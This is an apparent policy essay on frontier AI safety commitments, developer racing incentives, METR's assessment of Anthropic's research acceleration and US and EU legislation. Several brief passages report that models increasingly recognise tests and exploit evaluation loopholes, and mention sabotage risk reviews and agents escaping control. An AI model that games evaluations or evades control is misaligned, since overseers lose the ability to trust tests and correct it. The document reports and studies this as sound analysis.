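In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. The full text, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), adds a promise to share information supporting that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the clause.

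The reasoning behind it is respectable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already get elsewhere. If someone planning a poisoning can use a rival model without safeguards, OpenAI's refusal to help achieves little. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because each badly controlled model adds its own chance of one, just as each fast developer adds 2% in the example. Being more protective than the rival is also a low standard if the rival has almost no safeguards.

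Anthropic's framework originally went further. The company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A post by an Anthropic insider, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders now expect some effort from Anthropic but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans.

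Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It now promises to delay highly capable models if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. In the second case, Anthropic will match or exceed those competitors' precautions.

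Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell whether one is. The race model predicts the least safety in such a race, yet Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Still, a promise to match careful rivals is better than permission to follow careless ones. Developers can keep this kind of conditional promise over repeated rounds of the two-developer game if they can check on each other.

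### Reasons to hurry without a rival

Investors would want quick returns even from a monopoly. When Google's chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement in February 2023, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public by August 2026. The planned sales gave them another reason to show growth.

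Gan's model seems to attribute little of the rush to impatience, but only because it assumes that developers are very patient. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points, so developers need strong reasons to refuse it. Gan assumes that the three developers discount future earnings by 0.25% a month, and triples this because each counts only its own share of the danger. That accounts for 0.75 points and leaves 7.55 to be explained by rivalry. But 0.25% a month is only about 3% a year, a very low rate for people who fund AI companies. An investor who wanted 27% a year would discount by about 2% a month. Tripled, that accounts for 6 points and leaves only 2.3 to be explained by rivalry.

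Some developers also believed that releasing models would help make them safer. Under what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases a model, watches how people use and abuse it, and improves the safeguards. In Bing's first ten days, the public found a fault that Microsoft had not fixed, but only by being exposed to it. The approach is sensible when mistakes are visible, small and easy to reverse, but it would be a dangerous way to learn that a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

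OpenAI could defend its early releases because it thought the models were too weak to cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reports that, in tests so far, its most advanced models had been incapable of posing severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. On that view, some safeguards were not late, because there was nothing yet for them to prevent. The argument depends on the quality of the tests and weakens as models become more capable.

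Safeguards are also hard to build and hard to check. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a good result may not predict a model's behavior with customers. Frequent testing can also delay improvements to the tests. When Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment every three months, its teams had to focus on finishing assessments rather than improving their methods, and in October 2024 the company changed the interval to six months.

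Progress on safeguards is uneven as well. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could match all the participants in its public reward scheme combined at finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would finish by January 2027, but it did so in early October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The work still took more than seven months, long enough for about eight flagship releases at the pace Segreto measured for Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

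Safeguards took a long time to build because they were technically difficult, but that doesn't explain why developers released models before the safeguards were ready. Drug companies also face slow and uncertain tests, but they can't sell a drug while they are testing it. AI developers could sell their models in the meantime, and rivals and investors gave them reasons to do so.

### Does the market already reward safety?

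Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks developers already have enough reason to be careful. In September 2026, when other leaders were calling for a coordinated slowdown, he argued that people will not want AI agents that fail to do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He also pointed to the "significant liability" that companies face if their models cause harm (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, agreed that market forces were sufficient and said "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations" (Huamani, 2026). He thought companies should pause if they noticed a product was unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", and he called the choice between speed and safety a false one.

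In the example's terms, they are saying that the payoffs are wrong. If customers prefer careful developers enough to move 3.2 from the fast firm's side of the comparison to the careful firm's, being careful becomes the better choice without a regulator. Some evidence supports this. Meta delayed its own agent, Muse, by several months over safety and security, according to Zuckerberg (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a similar force in hiring in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He recalls asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, after which those companies became much more interested in it. Both men are describing their own companies favourably, but the incentives are real.

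However, customers can reward only the safety they notice and care about. Someone whose agent deletes the wrong files will switch to another. A fraudster will keep using an agent that helps him commit fraud, and his victims have no say in which agent he uses. Most users will never find out whether a model could help make a weapon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites social media as a precedent, arguing that healthy competition did not stop the spread of addictive recommendation algorithms, which people kept using.

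Liability covers harm to outsiders, but it deters a developer only if the damages are large and likely enough. In the example, the developer must expect to pay more than 160 of the 1,000 that an accident costs society. It may expect to pay far less if victims can't prove which model was responsible, or if courts disagree about whether the law covers a chatbot's answers. A company also can't pay more than it owns. Damages therefore deter ordinary injuries reasonably well but do little to deter catastrophes, where the gap between private and public losses is widest.

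Huang's claim that the choice is a false one is hard to reconcile with what developers report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) "have significant costs", though he thought those costs were justified. Huang's advice to pause when a product seems unsafe also relies on tests, and models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

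Investors may be more tolerant of caution than the race model implies. In mid-September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that nobody had named a model that would be delayed. On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would not start the initial training of its next model until January, at least six weeks behind schedule, because it wanted time to improve its safeguards (Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought that a leading company could spare six weeks. They might react less favourably to a delay by a company struggling to catch up. In the same essay, Amodei asked for laws to limit the speed of development,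 rather than relying on the market to reward other companies for following him.

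## Have developers kept their voluntary promises?

Anthropic could have chosen not to delay. Voluntary commitments are supposed to make this kind of caution more dependable. Leading developers have mostly kept their commitments to test models and publish information, though often late or incompletely. They have loosened several commitments that could have stopped a release.

| Commitment | Who made it | Main promises | Penalty for a breach |
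|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Test models before release, protect them from theft, report their abilities and limits | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and hold back models whose severe risks safeguards can't contain | None |
| Safety frameworks, from September 2023 | 12 companies by the end of 2025 | Test for named dangerous capabilities and add matching safeguards | None at first; fines in California since January 2026 for large frontier developers |
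| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies and President Trump | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | None |

A company that lies about its safety testing may still break consumer protection law. But several of the 2023 promises were to "invest" in or "prioritise" something, and it would be very hard to prove that a company had broken one of those.

### What the companies promised

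Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first White House commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September 2023, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised internal and external testing before release, defences against hackers and disloyal staff, and watermarks or other labels on AI-generated content. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best models of mid-2023, so GPT-4 was exempt.

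The companies said they intended these commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Anthropic removed the commitments from its website. When a watchdog group noticed the removal, the company said it still stood by the commitments.

The Seoul commitments were more demanding. Companies from several continents signed them, including Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Each agreed to decide what level of severe risk it considered intolerable and to publish, before a summit in Paris in February 2025, a framework for staying below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk low enough. Developers have made no stronger joint promise, although each company sets its own level and can change it later.

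Some signatories missed the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft framework ready for Paris, missed its own May deadline for finishing it, and published the final version in August 2025. Google had a framework, but 60 British parliamentarians accused it that August of breaking the Seoul promise to be open about testing, because it had published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

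The 2026 accord has fewer signatories and does not include Amazon or Microsoft, which signed in 2023. According to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), the companies agreed that auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and that they would try to stop their tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised them. None of the steps they describe requires a company to hold back a model that fails an audit.

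Under the timetable they accepted in December, the companies "committed" to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes this wording from the White House. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every date set so far without anyone outside it having completed an audit.

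Another voluntary scheme is even harder to check. The White House drew up a framework for vetting frontier models before release, in support of an executive order of 2 June 2026. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the White House had no plans to publish it and meant to share the details only with a select group of companies. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump in September to release it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what the companies agreed to or whether they are doing it.

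### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The details differ, but most of the frameworks have the same four steps, which Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 illustrates.

1. The developer names a dangerous capability and sets a threshold. One of Anthropic's was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
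2. The developer tests new models against the threshold. Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.
3. The result determines which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it had to add filters that scan conversations for weapons information and stronger protection against theft of the model.
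4. The developer releases the model or holds it. Anthropic released Opus 4 with these safeguards in place. If they had not been ready, the framework in force at the time would have required it to wait.

This is a constraint, since the filters cost money to build and sometimes block harmless questions. But the company sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can rewrite the rules. About a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. That may have been a realistic view of which thieves any company could stop, but it also made the standard easier to meet just before it first applied.

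### How the companies score

In their 2025 paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies with a detailed scoring guide based on the eight White House commitments from 2023. They gave credit only for conduct that companies had disclosed publicly. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

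The scores measure how much of a promise outsiders can confirm. A company that scored zero here may have protected its models but kept its defences secret because publishing them could help thieves. The scores are arguably the right measure for judging whether a public promise should reassure anyone, but they are a poor guide to which company's models are hardest to steal.

Safety frameworks get lower marks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The best scored 35% and the worst 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 52%, so the low marks are not just the result of a few careless companies. Nearly all the frameworks failed to set a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept or to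 define the level of capability at which it would pause development. The study graded what companies had written, not whether they followed it.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers both companies' documents and their conduct. Independent experts grade each company in six areas, using published material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) got some form of D. No company scored above a D for preparing to control AI more capable than people. The institute campaigns for much tighter limits on AI, and its choice of questions reflects that. Still, its ranking is similar to those in other assessments, with the same few companies ahead.

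### Promises that developers weakened

| Promise | What changed | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for controlling highly capable AI | It dissolved the team in May 2024. Sources told *Fortune* that the team never received that much | It was spreading the work across its research teams |
| OpenAI, 2023: track models' ability to persuade people as a severe risk | It dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 | Its usage rules and other policies would deal with the problem |
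| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | It removed the pledge in February 2025 | Countries were competing for leadership in AI, and democracies should lead |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause development if safeguards are not ready | It dropped the pledge in February 2026 | A lone pause would let less careful rivals set the pace |

The last two reasons concern competitors, as does OpenAI's clause about rivals' high-risk releases. Such exceptions undermine the Seoul commitments in particular, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not contain its severe risks, with no exception for what others were doing. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest scorers on the safety index, now make that exception. They could argue that they are still keeping the promise because each company decides which risks are intolerable,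 but on that reading the promise rules out very little.

Some revisions have added commitments while removing others. When Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause, it also introduced regular reports on the risks of its models and provided for outside review of some of them. This replaced a rule about its conduct with a disclosure requirement. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much the reviewers can see and what they are free to publish.

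### One threshold, checked from outside

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic would meet one of its thresholds if AI-assisted research doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The danger is that models could improve faster than people can learn to control them. Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

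METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, was able to compare this statement with the company's private evidence. It had been reviewing Anthropic's claims for about a year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's case that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, mostly because of evidence that had appeared since.

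METR's next assessment went much deeper. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR is funded by donations and does not charge the companies it evaluates, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

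METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The result may not extend to messier work that neither a computer nor a model can easily grade.

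It is less clear that AI alone had doubled the pace. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall pace had doubled, AI's share would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is slightly below the threshold, but METR's uncertainty is far larger than the shortfall. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the same report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

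METR also criticised the August risk report. Anthropic's private version had been less certain than the public one. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public sentence was therefore defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

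Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because details of how Anthropic sped up its research would help rivals do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell which motive applied to a given passage. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask for the full version, which would let public officials read it without giving it to competitors.

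METR did have some protection against its review being just for show. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on that material, and it could state its main conclusions freely. This was an improvement on its previous review of the August report, published two weeks earlier, which Anthropic could have vetoed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that the company redacted nothing from that earlier review, but they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

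### What followed when Anthropic met the threshold

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It had earlier told investors there that it "may imminently" do so. It based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the announcement concerns where the research is heading.

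Under the 2025 rules, a similar threshold would have required at least the next level of security, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it couldn't provide it. The 2026 rules have no such automatic pause. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model apply only when it has a clear lead or all its close rivals are careful, and neither condition obviously held in November. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the company's original filing to mean it would accept embedded evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

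Anthropic then slowed down alone, announcing a delay to its next model's training less than three weeks after the filing. The threshold may well have influenced that decision, but the framework doesn't seem to have required the delay. Anthropic had spent the year making its written rules less demanding.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic now wants to make this kind of access routine. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company announced that a METR team was getting access similar to that of employees and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic presented this partly as meeting the White House accord, but METR had started work seven weeks before anyone signed the accord, so it can't have been the original reason for the arrangement.

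Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture is a harder case than METR because it formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude. Accountants face the same conflict when they sell other services to a company they audit. American law restricts that practice for publicly traded companies, but no equivalent rule covers auditors of AI models.

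Other developers have also given METR access, though for less time. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence about whether AI agents could escape their control. The companies could decide which confidential facts appeared but could not edit the conclusions. The main difference between an invited evaluator like METR and an inspector is that any of the four companies could have refused, and METR could then only have told people about the refusal.

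### Did promises lead to laws or hold them off?

Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as a first draft of regulation. In their view, developers worked out how to write thresholds and test against them, and legislators then made the practice compulsory. The order of events supports this, since Anthropic published a safety framework two years before California required large developers to have one, and the law borrows the basic idea. A legislator who wanted to require such a document in 2023 would have had no example to copy. Rugaber and colleagues report that the signatories of the 2026 accord also left open turning their steps into law "over time".

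Critics think the promises relieved the pressure to legislate. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, explains how companies can use voluntary restraint to deter regulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety law would be worth 100 to the public and that campaigning for it would cost 30. People would campaign and end up with 70. If companies voluntarily provide safeguards worth 75, the law would add only 25, which is less than the cost of campaigning, so nobody campaigns. The voluntary safeguards prevent the law but leave the public slightly better off, with 75 instead of 70.

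The example depends on people knowing what the safeguards are worth. If they believe the value is 75 when it is really 40, they still don't campaign for the law, and end up 30 worse off than they would be with it. Whether a promise can be verified therefore matters more than whether it delays legislation. The record on verification is poor, since companies disclosed only enough to earn about half the marks on the 2023 commitments.

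Experience in the chemical industry is also discouraging. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies adopted a voluntary code called Responsible Care, which at first had no penalties or outside checks. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Unlike the early members of Responsible Care, a few AI developers have allowed outside checks, but none of the joint commitments since 2023 has required companies to allow thorough ones.

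The evidence that promises delayed AI laws is weaker. The EU completed its AI Act after the 2023 commitments, and California passed its law while both the 2023 and Seoul commitments were in place. Congress passed nothing on testing frontier models, but it had other reasons not to act, and no one can know what it would have done without the promises. The critics' best example is the accord. On the day he signed it, Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and promised not to support guardrails or other restrictions on AI. But he may have opposed restrictions anyway and simply found the accord convenient.

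The first reading therefore has more evidence behind it, but the achievement it describes is less impressive than its supporters suggest. A law built on companies' own frameworks keeps the flexibility of those frameworks. California can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. The law took effect in January 2026, and in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

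## Why have governments been slow to make binding rules?

California's law leaves developers considerable freedom, but many governments have no binding rules for frontier models. Five explanations are common. Officials knew too little about AI, and legislatures had no time. American politicians could not agree on whether a federal law should override state laws. Governments feared falling behind China. Leaders such as President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed new rules outright.

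Some governments acted years before others, and comparing them is a way to test these explanations. An obstacle they all faced can't explain much of the difference in timing.

| Jurisdiction | Binding rules aimed at generative AI or frontier models | When they applied |
|---|---|---|
| China | Security assessments and registration for public generative AI services | From August 2023 |
| United States (federal) | Reports to the government on the largest models | Ordered October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
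| European Union | Documentation, copyright and risk duties for general-purpose models | From August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| California | Published safety frameworks and incident reports for large frontier developers | From January 2026 |
| New York | Similar duties to California's | From January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | None by the end of 2025 | |

### The order that a president could cancel

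Biden issued Executive Order 14110 without Congress by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order required reports from developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but it did not let officials stop a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but had not completed it when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

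A president can issue or revoke an executive order alone, which makes it quick but fragile. Trump's Executive Order 14409, on frontier models, set up a voluntary review before release. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, describes a letter in which five Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards for judging a model's risk were opaque. A statute would have to specify who makes such decisions and on what grounds.

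### What California and New York gave up

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which covered frontier models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to have a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

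He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency in a report published in June 2025. Senate Bill 53 followed that advice. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The law sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation but does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

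The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban on deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, brought the bill close to California's law and cut the largest fines from $30 million to $3 million.

Both states acted fairly quickly once they settled for requiring disclosure. Their governors accepted some rules, but each used a veto or the threat of one to remove the provision that could have kept a model off the market.

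### Ten years, then three

Republicans in Congress first tried to override state AI laws without putting much in their place. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 to 1. That September, according to an index entry on GovInfo, the federal document service, a House member introduced H.R. 5388, which would have combined a national framework with another moratorium. House leaders also failed to add a provision overriding state AI laws to that year's defence bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

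Supporters of preemption say companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. The White House's legislative framework, as Biometric Update describes it, calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. It would leave states their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. The argument for uniform rules makes sense for model training, because a developer cannot easily train one model for New York and another for California.

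But state AI laws require less of companies than their number suggests. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that there are hundreds, and that most either do things like set up study committees or place no mandates on the companies that develop or use AI. The official summary of the main House bill names only three states with laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models: California, New York and Illinois.

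These few laws seem to have prompted federal legislators to act. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, recounts that House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their own draft only weeks after Illinois passed its bill and the White House issued its security order.

That draft, Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), would have overridden state laws on developing models for three years, but not state laws on using them. According to a question-and-answer document from the same office (2026), it would also have overridden part of a California law requiring large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video, replacing a binding requirement with voluntary standards developed by a federal agency. LawAI, a legal research institute, nevertheless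 called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, though it thought Congress should instead pass a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

After seven weeks of consultation, the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. It won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. Both groups signed a coalition letter, which ARI (2026) published in September, asking the Senate to set minimum standards and let states go further. Apparently, Public Knowledge could accept preemption to get a strong bill but still preferred a bill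 without it.

### Four proposals in Congress

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Four of them illustrate the disagreements.

| Proposal | Who would check the models | What could stop a release | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Private verifiers licensed by the government | An emergency order from the commerce secretary | Introduced July 2026 |
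| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | The Energy Department | Refusing to take part in the testing programme | Introduced September 2025 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | In dispute | A government order that the company could challenge in court | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner) | A new board in the Commerce Department | Failing to meet the board's binding standards | Blocked on 29 September 2026 |

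The FRONTIER Act would put developers in three tiers, which Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

1. Any company that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys it.
2. Companies that also have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and undergo a yearly audit.
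3. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would also need a verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend work on the model, its release or its use inside the company. A first order could last 45 days and a final order 90, and renewals would require a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

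These are stronger powers than any state has. But no one would have to approve a model before its release, and the verifier's benchmark is whether the expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. That benchmark could be very permissive, because the benefits of a model with a billion users are large and nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe with much confidence.

The bill defines a catastrophe almost exactly as California does, as an incident involving about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It would bar states from imposing their own new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described the preemption as limited to three years, though the official summary mentions no expiry date.

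A shorter bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department run a programme to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Developers could not deploy a model without taking part, and the penalty for doing so would be at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no standard that a model must meet. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued.

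The Senate draft has a more powerful sponsor, Republican majority leader John Thune. He has worked on it with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The senators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They disagreed about who should run the tests, and Stan reports that Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks. She opposed a light-touch approach, and also opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered the draft the most likely route to a law that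 year. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to both Cruz and Klobuchar in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

On the same day, while Trump was hosting AI executives at the White House, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent. Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that this procedure fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, so the attempt failed.

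Warner's bill would have given the safety board access to new models at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). At the release pace Segreto measured for Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, the board would often have had access to two unreleased models from the same company at once, unless the companies slowed down or the board treated small updates differently.

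Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with state laws, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". His own draft would reportedly also let the government block a model, so he and Warner disagreed mainly about who should hold that power and what Republicans should get in return.

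### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The EU started early on AI rules, but not on rules for the models that later worried people most. After about a year of discussion, its governments agreed on 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, to add general-purpose systems to the AI Act. They left the Commission to work out the duties later, but the European Parliament wrote some into its own version.

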